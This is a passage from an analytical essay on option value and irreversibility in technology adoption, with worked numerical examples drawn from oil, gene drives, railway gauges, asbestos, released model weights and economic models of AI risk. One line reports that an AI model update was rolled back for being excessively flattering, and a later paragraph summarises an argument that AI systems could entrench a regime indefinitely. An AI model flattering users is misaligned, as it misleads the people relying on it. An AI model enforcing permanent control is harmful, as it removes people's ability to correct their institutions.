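Oil drilling is a good test of the theory because the cost of a well is sunk, the oil will still be in the ground next year, and oil option prices can be used to estimate how much traders expect the oil price to move. Kellogg (2014) combined that estimate with data on drilling in Texas in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*. He modeled the firms' investment problem to calculate how strongly they should respond to changes in expected volatility, then compared this with what they did. The firms responded about as strongly as they should have under the model, and he found that ignoring changes in volatility would cost a firm a significant amount. Volatility estimates from option prices also explained drilling better than estimates from past prices, which suggests that the firms were looking ahead.

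*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports similar evidence from Canadian copper mines. In its statistical test, the net-present-value rule failed to explain capacity decisions, but a model based on option values satisfactorily explained both the size and the timing of the investments.

Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen (2007), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, studied manufacturing more broadly, using data on 672 British companies from 1972 to 1991. They measured uncertainty by how much a company's share price fluctuated, and examined how strongly its investment responded to changes in demand for its products. Companies facing more uncertainty responded less, and moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved the first-year response. This is what one would expect if uncertainty made firms generally more cautious, but it doesn't show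 whether any particular firm invested at the right moment.

Natural gas firms respond to price volatility in the direction the theory predicts, but they tend to drill too early and lose a substantial part of the option value. These findings are compatible because a firm can adjust its trigger for drilling sensibly when volatility changes and still set it too low.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that firms become more cautious when they expect uncertainty, but weaker evidence on whether they wait long enough. This evidence also comes from conditions that suit the theory unusually well. The information firms wait for is mostly about prices and demand, it arrives whether or not they invest, and the firm itself bears the loss from a wrong decision.

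### Applying the theory to public decisions

McDonald and Siegel thought their model applied to governments too. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* opens with the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Here V is the present value of the canal's benefits, and I is the construction cost plus the value of the recreation visitors would lose. The government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. The model is easy to extend to such decisions in theory, but its inputs pose problems.

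A firm counts only its own losses. Suppose that a company in the running example collects the benefit of 10 per period and the harm of 25 falls entirely on other people. The company would lose nothing if the news were bad, so by Bernanke's rule it has no reason to wait. If it had to pay for less than 40 per cent of the harm, its share would be below 10, and it would keep using the technology even after bad news. Waiting becomes the better choice only if it pays for more than about 87 per cent. A planner who counts everyone's losses would wait, so firms' rapid adoption of a technology is poor evidence that society has nothing to gain from delay.

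A planner may face two irreversible choices, one favouring early action and the other delay. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, apply real-options methods to a pollutant that builds up and decays slowly. Their planner can cut emissions once, at a sunk cost. Not cutting them commits society to years of damage, which is a reason to act early, but the money spent on cuts cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait. They find no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty about the stock of pollutant is small, but find that the planner should cut emissions immediately when it is large enough. They also report a contrary earlier result of Pindyck's, that more uncertainty about the social cost of pollution favours delaying the cuts.

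Either side of a dispute about regulation can therefore use the theory. Which side has the stronger case depends on which of the two steps would be harder to undo and on what is uncertain.

A further problem is that a planner would have to guess σ. Kellogg could estimate the expected volatility of oil prices from options, but nobody trades a security whose value depends on whether language models harm schoolchildren's learning. A guess of 20 per cent gives a trigger of 2 and a guess of 40 per cent gives 3.7, so the formula would not settle many arguments. The reasoning still holds without a market, because the two-period model needs only probabilities and payoffs, and Traeger states his version in terms of welfare instead of money. But the planner has to supply the probabilities and the discount rate, and other people may reasonably dispute them.

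The uncertainty may also differ in kind, because an oil price keeps moving for as long as there is a market, whereas a technology's harmfulness may be a fixed fact that people gradually discover. Bernanke's example of an urn fits this better than the trigger formula does. The urn represents an investor's beliefs, and its share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a good result. The investor adds a white marble after each good result and a black one after each bad result. With three white marbles and one black, the estimate is 75 per cent, and a single bad result lowers it to 60 per cent. With thirty white and ten black, the estimate is also 75 per cent, but a bad result lowers it only to about 73 per cent. Bernanke proves that the investor with fewer marbles should commit less now. For a new technology, the amount of experience behind an estimate may be a better guide to the value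 of waiting than any measure of volatility.

The theory also assumes that the opportunity will still be there after the wait. McDonald and Siegel contrast a patent holder with an innovator whose product others can copy, and they allow for a chance that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless. That chance has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With the inputs that gave a trigger of twice the cost, a 20 per cent chance each year of losing the opportunity lowers the trigger to about 1.3 times the cost.

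Competition does not always have this effect. Maoz discusses a 1993 result by John Leahy, who found that a firm in a market that anyone can enter should use the same trigger as a firm with no competitors. High prices attract new firms, which bring prices down, so competition reduces the good outcomes, and under the bad news principle those don't affect the timing. But if a rival can take the whole opportunity, a firm that waits may get nothing even if the news is good. Governments often face this kind of rival, since a country that holds a technology back cannot stop others from adopting it first.

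Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who study business strategy, make a more basic objection in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). They argue that many decisions managers make in stages are not options in any useful sense, because an option limits losses only if the holder can tell when to give up. The holder of an oil lease can tell fairly easily, because everyone can see the price of oil. But a firm that gets disappointing results from a new technology can change the design or look for another market, and nobody can prove that every possible use has failed. The project continues, and the small first payment leads to a long commitment. A company's pilot of an AI tool can continue in the same way if nobody has decided what result would end it.

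In the running example, waiting is worth 7 because the planner is sure to reject the technology if the news is bad. Suppose instead that there is some chance the planner would adopt it despite bad news, for example because too many people have made plans around it by then. Each ten percentage points of that chance lowers the value of waiting by 0.45. Once the chance is above about 44 per cent, the planner would do better to adopt at once.

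The usual reply to Adner and Levinthal is that firms can fix the problem by managing the option better. A firm can decide in advance on a deadline and on what result would count as failure, and can give the decision to someone who did not start the project. This restores the discipline, but a firm that stops on schedule will sometimes miss a good use that it would have found by chance if it had continued. The loss is probably smaller for an authority that is waiting to find out about harm. It has one fairly definite question to answer and is not searching for a profitable use, so it can say beforehand what evidence would lead it to refuse.

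## What makes adoption hard to undo

An authority that knows what evidence would make it refuse a technology could also use the technology while that evidence comes in, as long as it can withdraw the technology afterwards. So far, the running example has covered only the extremes, in which the planner can withdraw the technology freely or not at all.

### How much irreversibility is enough

Let η, the degree of irreversibility, be the probability that nobody can withdraw the technology once it proves harmful. The rest of the running example stays the same, including perfect news after the first period. In the second period, a harmful technology costs 15 if the planner is stuck with it and nothing if the planner withdraws it. The two choices are worth:

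- Adopt now: 2.5 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 × η = 9.5 − 4.5η
- Wait: 7

Waiting is better only if η exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. A planner who sees an even chance of being able to withdraw the technology should therefore adopt it now. In general, waiting is better when η exceeds (b − pd) / [p(d − b)], and this threshold is sensitive to the probability of harm:

| Probability of harm | Waiting is better if η exceeds |
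|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (so never) |
| 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0 |

Most withdrawals fall somewhere between complete success and complete failure. Suppose the planner can always remove a harmful technology, but only at a cost of 10. Adopting now is then worth 9.5 − 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, the same as if η were 10/15, or two-thirds. It is also worth 6.5 if removal is free but two-thirds of the second-period loss continues because the damage lingers or the removal is slow. So η can also stand for the share of the avoidable loss that the planner should expect to suffer after trying to withdraw. Sunstein likewise suggests treating reversibility as a continuum and asking what it would cost to reverse an effect.

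Imperfect news makes the requirement stricter. If the news has a probability q of revealing a harm and never gives a false alarm, adopting now is worth 5 + 4.5q(1 − η) and waiting is worth 2.5 + 4.5q. Waiting is better only if q × η exceeds 5/9. The two are multiplied because permanence matters only when the news would have led the planner to withdraw. If q and η are both 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the planner should adopt at once, although either value would be high enough if the other were 1.

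For the same reason, η has to be estimated for the case where the technology turns out to be harmful. A tool that might harm people by making them dependent on it may be very hard to withdraw if it does, even if it would otherwise be easy to withdraw.

### Time's direction and Sunstein's two conceptions

Sunstein argues that when environmentalists call a change irreversible, they mean roughly that it is large, lasting and for the worse. He is answering the objection that every act is irreversible because time runs one way. His examples of such acts include a couple's holiday in Greece and building a highway. A government can tear the highway down later, but it can't use the land for something else in the month when the highway was there. Permanence alone is not enough for the narrower meaning, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for a special principle to prevent it.

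In the running example, a planner who adopts a harmful technology loses 15 in the first period and never gets it back, even if withdrawal is free. The expected first-period payoff of 2.5 already includes that possible loss. A planner who waits gives up the 2.5 and never gets that back either. Because time can't be reversed, both choices involve losses that can't be recovered, and the calculation counts both. η instead measures whether the harm continues after people have discovered it.

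Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have two different losses in mind: the loss of flexibility, which is the idea behind option value, and the loss of something without a substitute, such as a species or a wild river. He claims that money and other goods cannot replace such things. An artificial watercourse would not make up for a wild river, for example, because people valued the river partly for its origin and history. He does not claim that these things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against other goods all the time.

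Either kind of loss can occur without the other. A firm that has built an unprofitable factory has lost flexibility but nothing unique. If a government destroys a rare forest when no further information could change its decision, it loses something unique but no option value. Uniqueness mainly affects the size of the harm in the calculation. The price of a substitute puts a ceiling on the loss, but if there is no substitute, the planner has to judge the whole loss directly, and people may disagree widely about it.

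### Files and organisms that multiply

A language model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but people who had downloaded the weights kept their copies.

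The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is closer to the case in the argument, because researchers found a problem after its release. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train the model included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. The Observatory recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing versions without added safeguards. The company Runway deleted its copy from the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why, but other people's copies remained available.

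Removing every copy of a popular file of this kind is almost impossible. Reducing how much people use it is somewhat easier than reducing how many people have it. Large websites can refuse to host a model, courts can punish companies that sell it, and most users eventually move to something newer. All this does less to stop someone who wants the old model for the purpose that made it harmful.

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it much more easily. In April 2025 OpenAI began rolling back a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Retirement can be reversible too. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

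Hosting still leaves η above zero, because a thief may copy the weights, and code that customers have written with the model stays in use. But it can lower η enough to change the decision. If η is 0.2 for a hosted model and 1 for released weights, then in the running example hosting is worth 8.6, waiting is worth 7 and releasing is worth 5. The planner should offer the hosted model now and put off the decision about the weights. This assumes that the two forms of access bring equal benefits. Released weights let outsiders study and adapt a model without its developer's permission, and if that added more than 3.6 over the two periods, releasing at once would be the best choice.

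Some technologies can copy themselves. A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024. According to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, and the research project Target Malaria hopes to hold field trials by 2030. The evidence on whether a release could be reversed therefore comes from models and cage experiments.

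Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled gene drives that alter a population without shrinking it. They found that even the least effective drives reported at the time were likely to spread widely. Some scientists had expected resistant genes to stop a drive from spreading efficiently, but in the models resistance only kept it from reaching every animal in a large population. A country that used such a drive against its own pests might therefore be deciding for other countries as well. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, raised this risk of accidental spread when New Zealand was reportedly considering gene drives against invasive mammals.

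The best test of a gene drive countermeasure so far is in *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers bred an "anti-drive" mosquito that makes a protein which blocks the drive from copying itself. In a medium-sized cage with only the drive, every mosquito carried it after 168 days, and the population died out after 274. In a matching cage where they also released anti-drive males, the drive was gone by day 180. In the large cages, the drive alone made the population sterile from day 88. With the anti-drive, the population survived, but between 5 and 20 per cent of the mosquitoes still carried the drive over the last 60 days.

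This is encouraging, but the researchers ran only one cage for each condition and kept releasing anti-drive mosquitoes until the end. Doing the same across a region of Africa would be a much larger undertaking. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (2024) still describes ways of reversing a released drive as theoretical.

Stopping a gene drive is also easier than restoring the original population. The 2024 review *Gene drives* describes a genetic element that disabled the drive's cutting enzyme in more than 99 per cent of cases in fruit flies, but left the disabled drive in their genomes. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* (2019) explains that a second drive that cut out the first would leave its own synthetic DNA behind.

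Designers can avoid some of this, and so partly choose η, by building a gene drive that disappears. *A self-eliminating allelic-drive reverses insecticide resistance in Drosophila* (2024) tested an element in fruit flies that can turn resistance genes back into their ordinary form but cannot copy itself. If the element harms the flies' health, it soon dies out, and only the changed proportion of resistant flies remains.

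### Equipment and networks

Technologies that cannot multiply can still be hard to leave, because of the equipment and the other users around them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred wider track. But track and rolling stock last a long time and wear out at different times, so a railway that replaces one has to match the other. Each railway also gains from using the same width as its neighbours. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it.

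In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how increasing returns can commit a whole economy to one technology by chance. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time and are equally likely to prefer either. In Puffert's numerical example, a newcomer's preferred technology is initially worth 10 and the other is worth 8, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later adopters. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who would have preferred B choose A, so everyone after that chooses A. Until one technology is locked in, which takes about 440 adoptions on average, A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each adoption.

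Arthur also considered a case in which everyone agrees about the payoffs. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so everyone chooses A. If there are more than 61 adopters, they would have done better in total if they had all chosen B. After ten adoptions of A, the next adopter would need a subsidy of 7 to be indifferent between A and B, and after ninety, a subsidy of 15. Adoption therefore becomes harder to undo as it spreads, and a planner can undo a small trial more cheaply than general use.

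Lock-in in this sense can still be reversed. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, calls an outcome inflexible if a very small change in the payoffs can no longer alter anyone's choice. His example is the side of the road on which people drive. A small payment would not persuade one driver to change sides, and he concludes that policymakers have to use other means. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right by having the whole country change over on one day, 3 September 1967, after its parliament voted for the move in 1963.

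In 1995, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised the broader objection that people who foresee a better outcome can profit from bringing it about. For example, the supplier of B could sell below cost at first and raise the price once enough people had joined. If nobody finds this worthwhile, the cost of changing is probably greater than the benefit. Puffert replies that the disputed cases typically involve poor foresight, and cites Paul David's point that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the different paths are worth. A planner waiting for news about harm is in that situation. The objection is also weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. The supplier of a safer technology can recover its early losses only from its customers, who may not be willing to pay for other people's safety.

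Nuclear reactors are a standard example of lock-in. According to Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, came to dominate the market although experts considered them inferior to other designs. In Gans's (2024) summary of Cowan's history, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer, but light-water reactors were chosen for nuclear submarines. Companies then invested in that design for power stations, and it improved while the others fell behind. One type of light-water reactor still dominates among the plants under construction (Nuclear Engineering International, *Pressuring light water*).

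The history of light-water reactors is good evidence that one design can shut out its rivals, but weaker evidence that a country cannot give up nuclear power altogether. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it closed the last three in April 2023. The phase-out took twelve years and Germany had to replace the electricity, but increasing returns to light-water reactors did not prevent it.

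### Users, institutions and interests

People also invest in a technology by learning to use it. In David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, early schools of touch-typing taught that layout, so offices bought the machines that trained typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. It is doubtful that this did much harm. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies in which the rival Dvorak layout was at most 2 to 6 per cent more efficient, too little to repay the cost of retraining. A technology's persistence therefore doesn't prove that keeping it is a costly mistake. But a replacement has to be better by enough to cover what people spent on learning the old one, and that amount grows with use.

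Users can also delay a withdrawal that is technically easy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model for good about six months later. The delay mattered little here, but an organisation that had rebuilt its work around a model would have had stronger reasons to object.

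Institutions can become committed to a technology before anyone has used it. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Sunstein discusses a 1989 case in which Judge Stephen Breyer considered whether a court should halt a project that the agency had not studied properly. Breyer thought that a late study might have little influence, partly because of a psychological "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". A court order that stops the work early keeps the study useful. Such commitment is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument, that the decision can still respond to information when it arrives.

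Adoption also creates groups that gain from the technology and will defend it. France banned asbestos from January 1997. Canada, which mined and exported it, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. Canada introduced its own ban in 2018, several years after its last mines had closed. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but manufacturers sued and an appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type still in use there, until 2024, and it gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to stop using it.

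The delay in the American case had little to do with missing information. A planner who estimates η only from the technical difficulty of removal will therefore underestimate it if the people who profit from the technology are well organised and the people it harms are not.

### Technologies that societies did withdraw

Governments have nevertheless withdrawn widely used technologies. Three well-known cases involved large industries, and all of them took decades:

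| Technology | Early warning | Main restrictions | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans | 1974 | International treaty agreed in 1987 | 1996 in richer countries, 2010 in developing ones, with small exemptions |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | United States, from 1973 | 1996 on American roads; Algeria became the last country to stop, in 2021 |
| Asbestos | 1930 | National bans, mainly from the 1980s | 1999 in Britain, 2005 across the EU; some countries still allow it |

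The direct cost of change was often modest compared with the harm. Richer countries have put more than $4 billion into a fund that helps developing countries stop using CFCs and similar chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1985 that sharply cutting the lead in petrol would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits several times larger. Asbestos cost much more to deal with, because it was already inside buildings and people's lungs. The research organisation RAND estimated that American companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos lawsuits by the end of 2002.

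Gans contrasts CFCs and leaded petrol with petrol-driven cars. Scientists have known for many decades that electric cars pollute less, but large numbers of drivers have only recently begun to switch. For CFCs and leaded petrol, regulators encouraged research on replacements before requiring people to use them. The replacements cost more at the time but did the same job, so a ban on CFCs didn't mean giving up refrigerators. (The first replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.)

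This suggests that society can lower η in advance by paying for research into alternatives. But Gans finds that research on the leading technology is sometimes a better use of the money, because it can raise the technology's benefits until it is worth keeping even if it proves harmful. In the running example, the benefit would have to exceed 25 per period. This works only if the benefit can realistically outgrow the harm, which is less likely if the possible harm is catastrophic.

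The time that withdrawal takes counts toward η. If a ban takes effect halfway through the second period, half of that period's loss has already happened, so η is 0.5 even if the ban then succeeds completely. The three cases are also a favourable sample, because people remember the bans that worked.

### Losses that remain after withdrawal

A technology's effects can continue after people stop using it. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066, about seventy years after richer countries stopped making most CFCs. Asbestos causes cancers that appear decades after exposure, so people who worked with it before the bans are still dying of them.

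Farmers in South Asia began giving the painkiller diclofenac to cattle in the 1990s, and vultures that fed on the carcasses died of kidney failure. Researchers identified the cause in 2004, and India banned the veterinary drug in 2006. By then, India's most common vulture had declined by more than 99 per cent. The government could act quickly because farmers had another painkiller available, but vultures breed slowly and the population has not recovered.

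Writers on the long-term future are concerned with the extreme of this scale. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes human extinction, after which nobody is left to use any information, and permanent dystopia, in which people survive but cannot change the system they live under. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discusses the related danger of value lock-in, in which one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. Information may keep arriving under such a regime, but those in power do not intend to act on it. Some of these writers therefore recommend a long reflection before humanity makes any choice of this kind.

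The running example can show why these cases receive special attention. Suppose N periods follow the first instead of just one. If a failed withdrawal is permanent, the harm continues through all of them, and waiting one period for perfect news is better when η exceeds 5/(9N). With ten later periods the threshold is about 0.06, and with a thousand it is below 0.001, so a very small chance of permanence is enough to justify the delay.

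The result is different if the technology is only hard to remove. Suppose the planner can try again to remove it in every period, and each attempt fails with probability η. The expected number of further harmful periods is η + η² + η³ + …, which never exceeds η/(1 − η). Waiting is then better only if η is above about 0.36, however long the future is. If η is 0.3, the planner should adopt at once, but doing so in the first case, with a thousand periods to come, would be a serious mistake. So someone who argues for delay because the future is very long needs to show that the harm might be permanent, not just expensive or slow to reverse.

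Irreversibility is fairly easy to show for extinction and much harder to show for a political regime. Every past empire that claimed to be eternal has ended or changed, often because a ruler died, successors disagreed or outsiders invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove some of these causes. Software can preserve a precise statement of a ruler's goals indefinitely, and AI systems could keep enforcing them without ageing or changing their loyalties. This claim can't be tested against history because no past regime had such technology.

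Entrenchment is sometimes deliberate and welcome. Sunstein points out that people adopt constitutions partly to give up flexibility, since firm rules can protect them from interest groups and from their own short-sightedness. But most constitutions include an amendment procedure, which keeps η below 1.

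## Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change its course fairly easily, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is part of everyday life, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

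The effects of a technology may be hard to foresee early on because nobody has done the research yet. In that case, a society that delays adoption will learn more and still be able to act. But some effects, such as traffic jams and suburbs, may appear only once millions of people drive. If so, a society that delays adopting cars will keep its options open without learning which one to choose.

### News that comes with time

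Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information about a new technology's risk arrives with time, however much the technology is used. Each sector in their model can use an old technology or a new one that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. Sectors can switch freely between the two until a disaster strikes. Each sector using the new technology at that point has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers permanent damage.

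The planner starts with a probability µ that a disaster is coming and lowers it as quiet years go by. A sector should adopt when this condition holds:

N − O > µλη × [O / (r − g₀) + (k − 1) × N / (r − g₁)]

- N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g₁ and g₀ are their growth rates.
- λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, so µλ is roughly the chance of a disaster this year.
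- r is the discount rate.
- k is the damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N.

(This version leaves out a term for how well the technology suits each sector, which Acemoglu and Lensman set to 1 in their calculations.)

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. The right side is the chance that it gets trapped this year, multiplied by what it would then lose. A trapped sector loses everything the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

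Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with numbers for AI. They start with a 20 per cent probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuses too. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. For the new technology they try growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent, based on a forecast of what AI and other automation could add to American growth.

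They find that the technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector with the slower growth rate, and almost 60 years with the faster one. Solving the condition for each year gives the following path, as long as no disaster happens:

| Year | Probability of disaster | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
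| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The least dangerous sectors, with k = 1, adopt first, in about year 18 with slower growth and year 9 with faster growth. The last term of the condition disappears for these sectors, so with these inputs they should adopt once the new technology's output exceeds the old one's by a share of 1.25µ. This threshold is 25 per cent at the start and falls to about 11.5 per cent by year 18, when the slower-growing technology's lead reaches it.

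Both technologies start at equal quality in this calculation, so waiting in the early years loses almost nothing. A technology that was 25 per cent more productive from the first day would be worth adopting immediately in the least dangerous sectors. With slower growth, however, it would still not reach the most dangerous sectors until about year 34, compared with year 43 under an equal start. The equal start explains why adoption begins so late, but only a small part of why it takes so long to finish.

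The falling probability of disaster matters more. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1 per cent a year however many years passed without one, then with slower growth the first sectors would wait until year 37, and the most dangerous 30 per cent would never adopt. The planner in this model waits at first because the risk of getting trapped this year outweighs this year's gain, and adopts as years without a disaster lower the risk and the technology improves. The prospect of more good news does not affect the decision, because a sector that adopts today can still switch back later if no disaster has struck.

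### Why a better technology may deserve slower adoption

The faster-growing technology starts earlier but falls behind from about year 22. This is odd, since it is the more valuable one if no disaster happens.

For example, a sector with damage of three times its output would have a 0.5 per cent chance of getting trapped in the first year. With slower growth, the loss from getting trapped would be about 193 times the sector's current yearly output, so the expected loss would be 96 per cent of a year's output. A more productive technology would also do more damage, so the sector should adopt in that year only if the new technology produced at least about 4.4 times as much as the old one. With faster growth, the loss from getting trapped would be 1,050 times the sector's current yearly output. No productivity advantage would then justify adopting that year, because each extra unit of output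 would add five units to the expected loss.

The loss is so much larger for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, because a language model that writes better also writes more convincing disinformation. Second, when output grows almost as fast as the discount rate, output in the distant future is worth nearly as much today as output next year, so a few years' delay at the start is a small loss compared with a permanent one. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the optimal amount of adoption falls towards zero.

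The result depends on the damage growing as the technology improves. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage fixed in an online appendix, faster growth speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Growing damage is a plausible assumption for disinformation or cyberattacks, but a less obvious one for a harm such as pupils losing practice at writing, which a mediocre program might cause as easily as an excellent one.

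The slow start and later acceleration also depend on how sectors differ. In the main calculation, sectors differ in the damage they would suffer. In the appendix, they differ in what they stand to gain, and learning tends to make adoption quick at first and slower later.

A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes people can find out that the technology is safe while nobody in the economy is using it. With slower growth, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet over that time the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman call the assumption a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable if laboratories keep testing the technology or another country is using it. Otherwise the planner learns very little from a year without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion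 that early adoption might help society to learn, though it might also increase the risk.

### News that comes from use

Gans models learning by use. A planner chooses what share x of the economy adopts a technology in the first of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability that the harm comes to light before the second period is also x. The planner learns nothing if no one adopts the technology, and is certain to find out whether it is harmful only if the whole economy adopts it.

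In the running example with permanent adoption, three amounts make up the value of adopting a share x at first:

- The first period brings an expected 2.5x.
- With probability 0.3x, the harm comes to light and the planner stops. The share x that has already adopted loses 15 per unit in the second period, for an expected loss of 4.5x².
- If no harm comes to light, the planner extends the technology to everyone. This adds 2.5 + 4.5x to the expected value.

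The total is 2.5 + 7x − 4.5x², where x is the share of the economy that adopts. Adopting nowhere is worth 2.5 and adopting everywhere is worth 5. The best choice is to adopt in 7/9 of the economy, or about 78 per cent, which is worth 5.22. When perfect news came with time instead of use, the planner did best to adopt nowhere and wait, for a value of 7.

If adoption is reversible, the loss of 4.5x² disappears, and adopting everywhere at once is best, with a value of 9.5. If adoption is partly irreversible, to degree η, the loss is 4.5ηx², and the planner should adopt everywhere unless η exceeds 7/9. In the earlier case, where perfect news came with time, waiting was better once η exceeded 5/9.

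Gans compares each case with what the planner would do if no news were coming. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt on present evidence, which in the running example means a probability of harm below 0.4.

| Source of news | Reversible adoption | Permanent adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt more now | Adopt less now if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| Time | No change | Adopt less now if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

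The table gives only the direction of each effect. In the running example, the best share to adopt permanently in the first period is as follows, if the news that comes with time is perfect:

| Probability of harm | No news | News with time | News from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| 0.42 | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

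At 0.42 the planner expects to lose money in the first period but should still adopt in nearly half the economy, because the trial may show that the technology is safe enough to extend. Learning by use weakens the case for caution here but does not remove it. At 0.3 and 0.35, a planner who learns from use should still adopt less than one who expects no news.

Some formulas in the January 2024 draft of Gans's paper do not follow from its own objective. Working them out again for the running example gives different numbers:

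- When adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt everywhere if the probability of harm is below 2b / (b + d), which is 0.57. The draft's formula gives 1.33, which cannot be a probability.
- When adoption is permanent, the best share is (1 − p)b / [2p(d − b)], up to a maximum of 1. At p = 0.3 this is 0.78, but the draft's formula gives 1.06.
- A pessimistic planner also has to compare the best trial with never adopting, which is worth 0. The trial is better only up to a probability of harm of about 0.446. The draft puts the limit at 0.5.

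The directions in Gans's table still hold after these corrections, but a pessimist has reason to experiment over a narrower range than the draft suggests. The abstract of Gans's 2025 published version keeps the general conclusion that learning by use favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. An early test might also make a useful technology look harmful. For example, generative AI may discourage pupils at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them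 by offering personal tuition.

Learning by use also requires that society survive the harm. In the running example, a harmful technology causes a loss of 15 in the first period, and the planner then applies what it has learned. If a catastrophe leaves nobody able to respond, learning by use is worthless, and the planner has to rely on whatever can be learned from tests beforehand.

### How large a trial should be

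Gans assumes for simplicity that a trial in half the economy has a one-half chance of revealing a harm. The best size for a trial depends heavily on this assumption. If s is the chance that a trial of size x reveals a harm, the value in the running example is:

2.5 + 2.5x + 4.5s(1 − x)

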